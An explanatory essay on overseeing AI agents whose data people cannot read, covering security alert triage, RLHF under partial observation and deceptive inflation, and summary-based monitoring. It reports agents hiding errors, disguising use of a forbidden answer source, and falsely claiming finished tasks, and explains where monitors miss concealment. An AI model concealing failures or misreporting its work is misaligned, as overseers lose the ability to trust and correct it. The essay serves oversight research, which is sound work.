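# Overseeing AI agents that act on data people cannot read

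## What the overseer cannot see

Some AI agents work on data that no person reads, such as network logs, industrial sensor streams, or the positions and plans of a fleet of robots. The people responsible for these agents judge them by a much smaller summary, which might be a written report, a dashboard or a list of alerts. Whether they can catch an agent's mistakes depends on what the summary leaves out.

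Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed recorded activity from an enterprise network and had AI agents investigate the alerts it set off. For each alert, an agent could search the logs and then had to close the alert as harmless or pass it to a human analyst. In one replay, which covered five days, an attacker requested a long list of guessed web addresses to find out which pages a server held. One of these requests set off an alert. The agent searched the logs for the address in that request, found only the alert it had started from, and closed it. The attacker had requested that address only once, so searching for it could not turn up the other requests.

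The experiment involved no human analysts, but an analyst checking this closure would have a one-line alert and the agent's note that it looked for related activity and found none. Both would be accurate. The evidence that would overturn the closure, a run of similar requests from the same sender, would be in logs that the analyst had no particular reason to open. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment where an unaided person would have noticed the error, would make the analyst even less likely to open them.

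The *agent* is the AI system that receives data and takes or recommends actions based on it. The *overseer* is the person or team who must judge the agent's conduct and stop or correct it. The *raw record* is the full data the agent acts on, such as log lines, packets, sensor readings and robot states. Much of it is *telemetry*, the measurements and event records that machines automatically send to a central system. The *view* is what the overseer gets instead of the raw record. A view can be useful. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) mentions the speedometer, which lets a driver judge speed better than by eye.

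### Why people cannot read the data

The most obvious obstacle is the volume of data. Merlach, Trevisan and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Large-Scale Network Flow Records*, captured one day of traffic at the edge of a university campus. They kept only flow records, which are short descriptions of each connection. By an estimate they cite, these take up less than a thousandth of the space of the full traffic. The day still produced 14.3 million records with 175 numerical measurements each, or about 2.5 billion numbers. A person reading one record per second without stopping would need more than five months.

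Other data is unreadable even in small amounts until someone chooses how to plot it. Distributed acoustic sensing turns an ordinary optical fiber into a long row of strain sensors, which can run beside a pipeline and pick up disturbances. *FiLark* (2026), which presents software for such data, gives the example of a system with 6,000 channels, each sampled 1,500 times a second. That makes nine million strain readings a second and roughly 3 terabytes a day. An engineer can plot a section of this data as a colored picture of position against time, but what is visible depends on which section, filter and color scale the engineer chooses.

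Data can also arrive too fast for a person to review. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the CMS detector observes proton collisions and has to discard nearly all of them immediately. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that the first stage of filtering, which includes two machine-learning algorithms, cuts 40 million events a second to 100,000 and has 3.8 microseconds to decide whether to keep an event. About eight million events go by in the time a person needs to react to a light, roughly a fifth of a second. Nobody can recover an event rejected at this stage, as *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) points out, so a later audit cannot examine it. CMS does keep some events picked at random, which give physicists an idea of what the rest looked like.

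Finally, the relevant data may be spread across many sources. According to *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), a single investigation may draw on audit trails, remote-login records, records of which machine held which network address, and configuration data, each in its own format. Google's security platform alone maintains about 1,000 parsers, programs that each translate one log format into a common one. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) notes that analysts cannot see some attack patterns if they examine each source separately. The relevant events can also be far apart in time. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a sample of 596 alerts in which most attacks ended within four hours, but a few lasted more than a day and the longest lasted up to a month.

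A trained person can usually read any single line of a security log. A failed page request is common, and the line recording it is clear. Hundreds of them from one sender within minutes are a scan, but no single line shows this. To test how far a line's text can mislead, Tsegai and colleagues hid the time stamp and process number of each attack alert and looked for an otherwise identical line with the opposite label. They found one for three of the 225 attack alerts, so even a skilled reader could not tell from the remaining text whether those three lines recorded an attack.

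### Two neighboring problems

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside an AI model. Success there would help an overseer, but it would not remove the difficulty. Take an agent that follows one written rule: close every alert for which the searches return nothing. Anyone can understand this agent completely, and whether it was right to close Tuesday's alert still depends on what was in Tuesday's logs. Real agents can come close to this rule. One design that Tsegai and colleagues tested, in which each search result guides the next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches came back empty, against 30.3% when at least one search returned something. (They ran it on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of April 2025, so newer models may well do better.)

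Work on scalable oversight mostly deals with answers that are too hard for the overseer to judge. For example, a reader can see every line of a long mathematical proof but lack the skill or patience to tell whether it holds. When the data is unreadable, the judgment itself can be easy. An analyst who saw the attacker's requests listed together would recognize the sweep in seconds, but it is hard to find the right forty lines among millions and to know that they are the right ones. An overseer can face both difficulties at once if they can neither follow the agent's reasoning nor read its data.

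### Where people already work from a view

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's networks and investigates possible attacks. Computers, firewalls and login servers send their logs to a central system, where detection rules pick out suspicious events and raise alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how SOCs usually divide the work. Tier 1 analysts do *alert triage*, the first decision on whether to dismiss an alert as harmless or escalate it. Tier 2 investigates the escalated alerts, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for attackers the rules have missed. Large companies feed tens to hundreds of billions of events a day into the central system. The number of alerts varies enormously. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organization at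 roughly 100 a day, whereas *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) reports 24,000 to 134,000 a day between 2018 and 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose SOC has nine members. *SherAgent* reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert. At ten minutes each, even 24,000 alerts would take 4,000 hours of work a day, so software has to handle most of them. An AI agent that triages alerts takes over the tier 1 job.

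Operators in an industrial control room run a refinery, power station or pipeline from a distance. Sensors measure pressure, temperature, flow and level at thousands of points, and automatic controllers hold most of these values near their targets. The operators, often a handful per shift, watch schematic drawings of the plant with live numbers, trend lines for the past hours, and a list of alarms that appear when a value crosses a preset limit. In a disturbance, the alarms may come faster than anyone can read them. Operators change targets, start and stop equipment, and send a colleague to read a gauge when a number looks wrong, because sensors can fail. A separate safety system shuts the process down at a dangerous limit, regardless of what the operators and ordinary controllers do. An AI agent in this setting would adjust the targets or advise the operators. A gauge that a colleague reads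 in person is an *independent measurement* if the agent cannot alter it and its reading does not pass through the sensors or software that supply the control room's displays.

A robot operator may oversee several robots at once, for example in a warehouse or a search area. Each robot finds its own way around obstacles and reports its position, battery level, current task and perhaps camera images. The operator sees a map of the robots, a list of tasks and warnings, and only one or two video feeds, since nobody can follow ten at once. The operator spends much of the time assigning goals and responding when stuck robots ask for help. The operator can also drive a robot by hand through a difficult stretch, but the others then carry on with nobody watching. Some problems involve more than one robot and are hard to spot on a single camera. For example, when two robots are each waiting for the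 other to move, either camera shows what looks like a robot standing still for a good reason.

### Counting the mistakes

Four measures describe how well an agent or a person sorts real problems from harmless cases. The counts below come from AIDA, the triage system in the opening case, which Tsegai and colleagues also ran on a larger set of 1,247 alerts.

| | Passed to an analyst | Closed | Total |
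|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 218 | 7 | 225 |
| Harmless | 12 | 1,010 | 1,022 |
| Total | 230 | 1,017 | 1,247 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, here 218 of 230, or 94.8%. *Recall* is the share of real problems that the agent flags, 218 of 225, or 96.9%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of real problems that the agent labels harmless, 7 of 225, or 3.1%, which equals 100% minus recall. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real problems, 225 of 1,247, or 18%.

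The base rate of attacks strongly affects both an agent's precision and an overseer's chance of finding what it missed. At the Illinois center, Yang and colleagues could connect only about 0.01% of alerts with a true attack. Suppose AIDA made errors at the same rates there. Out of a million alerts, 100 would belong to attacks, and AIDA would pass on 97 of them along with some 11,700 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 94.8% to under 1%. The three missed alerts would lie among 988,000 closed ones, so an overseer who opened closed alerts at random would almost never find one. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these problems, since an agent that closed every alert without examining it would be right 99.99% of the time.

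The comparison is rough because the base rate depends on what counts as a real problem. Yang and colleagues count only successful attacks, and classify at least another 27% of alerts as failed attempts. Nearly all the attack alerts in the table come from scanning, which they would often have classified as only an attempt.

### Overseeing and controlling

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes three ways people can examine an agent's work: post-hoc auditing (after it finishes), real-time monitoring (while it runs) and steering (before it starts). Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents do ordinary lab tasks. They describe a few failures closely but don't estimate how often such failures happen.

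One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly separately and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. By luck that fly was close to the average, so the final figures passed, and only an audit of the steps revealed the error. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Such audits are slow, even when the log is in plain language. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east.

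Live monitoring adds time pressure, so it needs cues that a person can take in at a glance. For another task, the same researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two curves do not alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot is quick to read and draws on something the researcher knows about flies, but it can still miss an error of a single video frame. This error occurs when data pass between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, and it puts every label on the wrong frame while the curves still look normal.

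Steering means deciding in advance which files and tools the agent may use, how much it may spend, which actions need approval, and how much of the method to spell out. If the guidance is too sparse, the agent has to guess, but spelling out too much leaves the user with most of the work.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they also know the system's abilities and limits, can observe what it does, and can control its behavior. In the agent products they studied, builders tended to provide ways to intervene, and sometimes control, but to neglect knowledge and observation. They remark that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it. An unreadable record impairs observation most.

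Passi and Singh treat control as one ingredient of oversight, but Manheim and Homewood distinguish the two. In their account, control is applied before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight consists of policy or retrospective review and often aims to detect, repair or deter failures. Oversight can therefore prevent failures only through some form of control. Their distinction is the more useful one for data that people cannot read, because control does not always require someone to read the data. Engineers set the limits for a car's fuel injection beforehand, and no one watches the individual pulses. A SOC could likewise forbid its agent to close an alert unless a search had returned at least one record. But such a limit covers only failures that somebody foresaw. The agent in the opening case would have satisfied it, because its search returned one record, the alert itself.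 To discover that the limit was a poor one, a person has to examine closed cases, and needs a view to do so.

There are four main ways to produce one. A *summary* is a shorter account of the raw record written for a person, such as "one sender made hundreds of failed requests in a few minutes". An *anomaly flag* marks a part of the record that departs from the expected pattern, such as a sudden jump in that sender's requests. A *checkable claim* pairs a statement about the record with a test that someone other than its author can run. For example, the claim "this sender made no other failed requests that day" could come with a search that would find any others. In *adversarial critique*, a second agent tries to show that the first agent's conclusion is wrong or unsupported. It might object that the first agent searched for the address but never for the sender.

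## Why judging from a partial view can reward concealment

The agent in the opening case concealed nothing, because its search never returned the attacker's other requests. But if the company had its analysts rate closures from the alert and the note alone, and then trained the agent on those ratings, the training would favor whichever closures looked best in that view. An agent that found a log line that counted against closing the alert might then score higher by leaving it out of the note.

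Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out when judging from a partial view rewards concealment in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, a program learns from these comparisons to predict which output a person would prefer, and further training adjusts the model to produce outputs that the program scores highly. Earlier mathematical work on RLHF had assumed that the person sees everything that happened.

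### The argument

Lang and colleagues model an agent that sees the full state of its environment at every step. The person sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log, and different states can produce the same observation. The person uses these observations to form a belief about what happened, represented as a probability for each possible course of events. Given two runs to compare, the person tends to prefer the one with the higher expected value under this belief. The training program, however, is designed as if the person saw everything. It treats the preference as a judgment of the events themselves and adjusts the agent to be preferred more often.

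The model allows for some inconsistency in the person's choices. If one run looks better than another by an amount d, the person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where a larger β means a more reliable choice. Real people do not follow this formula exactly. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

Two quantities carry the argument. The true return, G, is the total reward of a run, added up over its states. G_obs is the return as it looks to the person, which is the average of G over all the runs that might lie behind the log, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

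G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here s is the run that took place, O(s) is the log it left, and B is the person's belief, given that log, that the run was s′. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Averaging G over the runs a policy produces gives the policy's true value, J, and averaging G_obs gives its apparent value, J_obs. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant, so it favors the policy with the highest J_obs.

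### An invented installation

This invented example simplifies one from the paper. An agent can try to install some software, which succeeds half the time. A success is worth +1 and appears in the log. A failure is worth −5 if the error is shown. The agent can also run the installer with error messages switched off. A failure then leaves a blank log and is worth −6, because the user has a broken installation and no warning. Not trying the installation is worth 0 and also leaves a blank log.

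Doing nothing is the best policy. An open attempt is worth −2.0 on average (half of +1 plus half of −5), and an attempt with errors hidden is worth −2.5.

A trusting person who sees a blank log assigns probability 0.9 to "nothing was done" and 0.1 to "hidden failure", and so values the log at 0.1 × −6 = −0.6. A suspicious person reverses the probabilities and values the same log at 0.9 × −6 = −5.4.

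| Policy | True value | As it looks to the trusting person | As it looks to the suspicious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Attempt, errors shown | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attempt, errors hidden | −2.5 | 0.2 | −2.2 |

Training on the trusting person's ratings produces an agent that hides its errors, the worst of the three policies. With the suspicious person's ratings, the agent learns to make its attempts openly, although it should have left the machine alone.

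A level of suspicion between these two would not help. If q is the probability the person gives to a hidden failure, doing nothing looks worth −6q and hiding looks worth 0.5 − 3q. Hiding always looks better than doing nothing because doing nothing always leaves a suspect blank log, while an attempt with errors hidden leaves one only half the time and otherwise shows a success. Once q passes 5/6, the open attempt looks better than hiding. Lang and colleagues derive the general threshold 5/(5 + r) for the original example, in which an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Here r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, which is 1 in the invented example.

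### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The person can overestimate or underestimate the value of a run. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero if there is no excess. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the person. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worth less.

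The trusting person values each hidden failure at −0.6, when its true value is −6. This overestimate of 5.4 occurs in half of all attempts, so it averages 2.7 per attempt, compared with zero for doing nothing. Hiding errors is therefore deceptive inflation. With the suspicious person, the open attempt is overjustification, because it clears up the doubt about blank logs but needlessly loses 2.0 in value. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with an adviser going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

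Their main theorem is that if the trained policy is not the best, and the best policy is not among the best-looking ones, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with the best policy. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J, the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its gap must be larger. The gap can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. In the trusting case, it grows by 3.3, from −0.6 to 2.7, because overestimation rises from 0 to 2.7 and underestimation falls from 0.6 to 0. The initial underestimation arises because the trusting person slightly undervalues an agent that does nothing. Hiding errors therefore meets both definitions here.

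The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent value. It doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or how much worse it is when they differ. Intent isn't part of either definition, and an agent can arrive at the hiding policy by trial and error without planning to deceive anyone. The incentive to hide also extends to events outside the agent's control. In another of the paper's examples, the trained agent gives up a reward to obscure the fact that the run started badly.

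Rating more cleverly does not always help either. Lang and colleagues describe an agent with three actions, A, B and C. C is best, but it occasionally produces the result of A instead. The results of B and C look identical to the person, so they must receive the same rating. If that rating is higher than A's, the agent learns to choose B, which never produces A's result. If it is lower, the agent learns to choose A, so no set of ratings leads it to C.

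### When modeling the person's view helps

Part of the problem is that the training program interprets ratings incorrectly, which suggests giving it information about what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A program that accounted for these raters' belief that they had seen a grasp could reward grasping instead of hovering.

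Even exact knowledge of the person's beliefs may not be enough to infer their values. The trusting person rates a blank log at −0.6, which is a weighted average of the values they assign to doing nothing and to a hidden failure. Those values could be 0 and −6, or they could be −1 and +3, since 0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 3 is also −0.6. A program that inferred the second pair would value the hiding policy at 2.0 and train the agent to hide its errors.

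Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. The matrix **B** turns the values of runs into the expected values of logs, and the matrix **Γ** turns the rewards of single states into the values of runs. The ambiguity is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, the set of changes to the values of runs that average to zero for every log and could arise from some change in the rewards of states. If zero is the only such change, the person's choices determine the true return up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

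In a second example, the ratings leave no ambiguity about the return function. An agent installs Python and then either stops or also installs a package called NumPy. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as stopping after Python. But because a run's return is the sum of the rewards of its states, the program can work out the value of stopping from other logs that are clear to the person. It can then use the rating of the unclear log to work out the value of the silent success. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. The ratings therefore fix only an average for the two kinds of success, and a return function that greatly favors the secretive kind fits them perfectly.

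Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, with two settings each. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings. A version given the simulated person's beliefs found it in three but still hid errors in the fourth, a CUDA setting, because of the ambiguity. The other CUDA setting was also ambiguous, and they attributed the success there to luck. When they varied the suspicion and the penalty for hiding, ordinary RLHF switched from hiding to open installation exactly where the formula predicted. The environments had only a handful of states, and a program supplied the human choices, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but reveal little about real raters or language models.

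Where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. Obtaining those beliefs is much harder, because an analyst does not hold a probability for every possible day of network traffic. Lang and Forré suggest that people think in features, such as whether an intruder got in, and they model a belief as the degree to which the person thinks each feature is present. The ambiguity then disappears if the person's beliefs, taken across all observations, are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They propose that an AI model's internal representations could stand in for the person's features, but have not tested this. Lang and colleagues also mention combining many easy-to-collect ratings based on the partial view with a few harder-to-collect ones based on full observation.

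### When withholding helps the person

An assistant can also have good reasons to keep data from someone. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies *assistance games*, mathematical models in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. Each may see things that the other cannot. An action counts as *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information.

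Sharing a reward with the person removes the assistant's motive for hiding errors. In Emmons and colleagues' version of the installation problem, logging starts switched off and an attempt succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the person does best to skip the experiment and get 0. With a log, the person can run it only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. Both receive the reward from the decision the person makes using the log, whereas under RLHF the agent's reward is the person's opinion of the log. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant who sees no more than the person does never has to interfere with what the person sees.

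An assistant with private information sometimes has good reason to hide information from the user. In one example, a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant can see which versions are compatible with the user's other software, but it cannot send a message and can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If it could tell the user which version to pick, it would not need to remove anything, although Emmons and colleagues note that real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

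In a second, more troubling example, a user is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster, and the assistant does not know whether the user prefers machines with graphics processors or ordinary processors. If both machines have ordinary processors, the user's choice does not reveal this preference. The assistant can learn it by making one machine look as if it has graphics processors and seeing which the user picks. It can then choose better for the user later, but it has shown the user something false. It would have no reason to do so if the user could state the preference.

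The third reason is human error. Suppose a command has two settings, one useless and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page shows which setting is better and by how much. A short help page shows only which is better, so the user expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues model the user as more likely to make a mistake when the options seem close in value. Putting their numbers into this model with β = 1 gives an average of 3.86 for a user who reads the manual and 3.93 for one who reads the short page. When the better setting is worth only 1, the user who reads the manual sees that the difference is small and picks the useless setting more than a quarter of the time.

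They also simulated a person choosing among five products. The person could see one quality of each product, while the assistant could see another quality of some of them and could block products from being chosen. When the assistant had no private information, every block lowered the average payoff. Blocking became more useful as the assistant could see more. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by blocking as many products as it could, which amounted to making the choice itself.

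A SOC agent that leaves 900 routine lines out of its report resembles the short help page, and one that leaves out the single line contradicting its verdict resembles the hidden error. Both reports are short, so the analyst can tell them apart only by knowing the agent's rule for omitting things. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. But that pair may require the person to act in implausible ways, such as choosing the worse of two machines as a signal.

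### Does the agent learn from these ratings?

Lang and colleagues' argument is about training. If a company buys access to a finished model and never retrains it, analysts' approval of the agent's closures will not make it more secretive. The company could still produce a similar effect by trying several agents or sets of instructions and keeping the one whose reports look best.

The model's developer may also have already trained it on human ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, a 48% increase. In a test set called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. This fits the theory,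 although the responses came from AI assistants, not from agents reporting on data the evaluators couldn't read.

In a closer test, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*) trained three small open language models as agents, rewarding them for the final outcome regardless of how they reached it. In one task, the agents answered factual questions using a search tool, but could also access a forbidden source of correct answers. Before training, they used the forbidden source in under 1% of cases. Afterward, all three used it in more than 99%, but they disguised the answers as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15% of cases.

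In another task, the agents played professionals with a hidden motive or an unreported mistake, and users asked them about it. After training, the deception rate rose from 88% to 93% in one model, but fell from 81% to 77% in the second and from 69% to 31% in the third. Li and colleagues write that training pushes deception to nearly 100% in all tasks, but these figures are inconsistent with that claim. The theory does not require a rise everywhere, because training rewards concealment only where it improves the score. As a remedy, they propose a form of adversarial critique, in which a monitor learns to expose deception from the full interaction.

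### Does the agent know what it leaves out?

Lang and colleagues assume that the agent sees the true state, but many false reports come from agents that don't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" as an agent claiming to have finished a task when the system's actual state shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, false successes made up 75.8% of failures among the agent designs that explicitly signal completion. The figure comes from comparing the agent's claim with the database, so it doesn't show whether the agent knew the claim was false. Rates were higher on easier tasks, because agents declared them finished after hardly looking.

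*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to the moment an agent unknowingly accepts faulty data from a tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signaled the failure, and when it did, the agents reported it honestly. Adding one sentence about failures to the instructions cut the dishonest answers about tenfold. A habit of concealment learned in training would probably not change so easily, so missing information better explains these cases.

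Other agents did have the information. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that gave a definite answer even though its log contained the entry "Dose found: None". Some agents made up a report, then read and analyzed it as if it were a source. In a case from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent had to revoke login credentials. Its tool calls failed, and it correctly noted that it had no access and that the status of the credentials was unknown, but it then reported the job as completed. A security team relying on that report would believe it had locked out an account that might still work. In all three of the benchmark's tasks, agents deceived more often when the researchers gave them an incentive to do so.

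*AgentDecept* (2026) counts silence as concealment only if it concerns a material fact the agent knew and would reasonably leave the user with a false understanding. Deceptive inflation is broader, since it depends only on how far the person overestimates the result. An overseer can't tell from the final report whether an agent missed a fault or noticed it and reported success anyway. The two failures need different treatment, because clearer error signals help with the first but do little about the second. Training the agent to answer questions about what it knows may not solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, the resulting agents report what the evaluator would believe.

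Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent can influence the log only by acting on the machine. Their theory therefore leaves out a problem that many overseers face, which is that an agent that writes its own report can directly influence what the overseer sees.

### Can the person learn the agent's policy?

In the installation example, the person interprets a blank log the same way whatever the agent's policy is. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem would disappear if the person knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. A person who knew that the agent always attempts the installation and hides errors would interpret every blank log as a failure and value the policy at its true −2.5, while a person who knew that the agent never touches the machine would interpret the same log as harmless and value that policy at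 0. Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic.

People can partly make up for what they cannot see by learning from experience. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a person and an AI system that each have private information and revise their beliefs after every round. The person learns what the system knew mainly by observing what happens after it acts. This works less well when mistakes stay hidden, as they tend to when an alert is wrongly closed.

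*RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which people rate an interaction before they can tell how it will turn out for them. It proposes simulating the later consequences and asking for the rating afterward. This could also help with a hidden installation failure, but only if the simulation included the fault that the log left out and so showed the software failing to start.

Training keeps changing the agent's policy, which makes the policy harder to learn. Emmons and colleagues show that a person can still form well-calibrated beliefs about an agent that changes between rounds if the person knows how the environment works, the agent's initial policy and the rule by which it changes. An analyst is unlikely to know that rule for a large language model, so it is more practical to check what the agent did. If the company inspected the machines behind a few dozen of the error-hiding agent's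 blank logs, it would find a failed installation every time. Its analysts could then rate that agent correctly, but they would have to check again after each round of training.

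## Summaries of the record

Most overseers will check a batch of closed alerts by reading a summary, often written by a language model, rather than by inspecting the machines. A summary is *lossy*, meaning that the raw record can't be rebuilt from it. A graph of hourly averages is lossy too, but it follows one fixed rule, so a reader who knows the rule knows what kind of detail is missing. The author of a written summary chooses what to leave out each time, and the reader doesn't see those choices.

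### Summarizing in layers

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Hierarchical summarization* handles longer records by splitting them into parts, summarizing each part, and then summarizing the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic used this method to look for misuse after its Claude models gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024.

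Each summary covers a single interaction, which consists of what the user sent and what Claude did in response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of mixed text and images. A model summarizes it in a few hundred tokens, covering the user's intent, any real-world outcome and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries can fit into the model's input at once. The model usually combines all of one user's summaries into a report that breaks down the kinds of use, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions. It also assigns a harm level, which helps determine which reports people review.

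The second layer is there because some harms are visible only across many interactions. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a filter that scores each interaction separately cannot distinguish the two. Written summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not explicitly cover such attempts.

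How the record is split strongly affects what the summaries reveal. In the case of the guessed web addresses, grouping the log lines by sender would put the attacker's requests together, and even a crude summary would probably include them. Grouping by web address would put each guess in a separate group, so the summarizer would see only one failed request at a time, as the agent did.

Each layer of summary can also lose details. If each of three layers keeps a given detail with probability 0.8, the detail reaches the reader with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about half the time. Even at 0.95 per layer, about one detail in seven is lost. These numbers are invented, and real losses are uneven. A scan of several hundred requests will appear in many parts of the record, so it has many chances to get through the first layer. A single successful login after the scan appears in only one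 part, where it may look so ordinary that the summarizer drops it before anything connects it to the scan.

### Omission, fabrication and emphasis

Suppose one sender made hundreds of failed requests and then logged in. A summary that leaves out the login has an *omission*. One that adds "the firewall then blocked the sender", when no firewall did, has a *fabrication*. A summary can also contain only true statements but have the wrong emphasis, for example by giving three paragraphs to a failed backup and mentioning the login in half a sentence at the end.

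A reader who has only the summary can rarely detect an omission unless the format exposes gaps, as a timeline does when it has no entries between two and six in the morning. A fabrication is easier to detect because it appears in the text. The reader may notice that it contradicts another sentence or something they already know, and if it only seems doubtful, they know what to look up. When the emphasis is misplaced, an experienced reader can still pick out the important fact, but a hurried one may miss it.

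In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) measured two of these errors in experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Most of the team worked at Google. The experiments covered the last step of an investigation, in which someone summarizes the findings for stakeholders, auditors and lawyers. Language models working alone omitted critical details in 35% of cases and introduced factual inaccuracies in 42%. Some cases may have had both faults, so between 42% and 77% had at least one. When analysts and models worked together, the analysts needed less effort, and the summaries became more readable and consistent.

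*DeepFaith* (2026), a paper on evidence-linked incident reports, takes these results to mean that language models are better at communicating findings than at reasoning about them unaided. That seems fair for the models of the time, and newer ones may make fewer errors. But the collaborative result is less encouraging for oversight than it looks, because the analyst knows the incident and can fill in a missing detail. An overseer can't do this if all they know of the incident comes from a report on logs that nobody opened.

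Security teams have strong reasons to use summaries anyway. SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described the time analysts spend filling in report templates and writing up alerts. One called summaries of threat intelligence "incredibly useful", since nobody could get through all the daily reports about new attacks by hand. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an account of an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites interviews with 28 security professionals at 26 organizations. They reported substantial use of language models but worried about reliability and verification.

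The Anthropic team reports much better results than Kramer and colleagues. Its staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The pass mark for accuracy was "Mostly", which allowed minor deficiencies. The raters had to decide whether a summary was good enough for judging harm. A summary can be good enough to identify a click farm but omit the time of the first login, which an auditor would consider critical. Readers can therefore learn little from a completeness score unless they know what the raters needed the summary for.

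Sumers and colleagues found the second layer harder to score because it contains more inference. A reviewer first read the report on a user. If it seemed to indicate a violation, the reviewer opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The reports were highly reliable. But reviewers opened the interactions only when a report already looked bad, so they could not detect a harmful user whose report looked innocent.

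### Who writes the summary

The acting agent is a convenient author for the summary because it knows which searches it ran and what it was trying to find out. But its training may have given it a tendency to conceal things, and it cannot report what its searches missed, such as the attacker's other requests in the case of the guessed web addresses.

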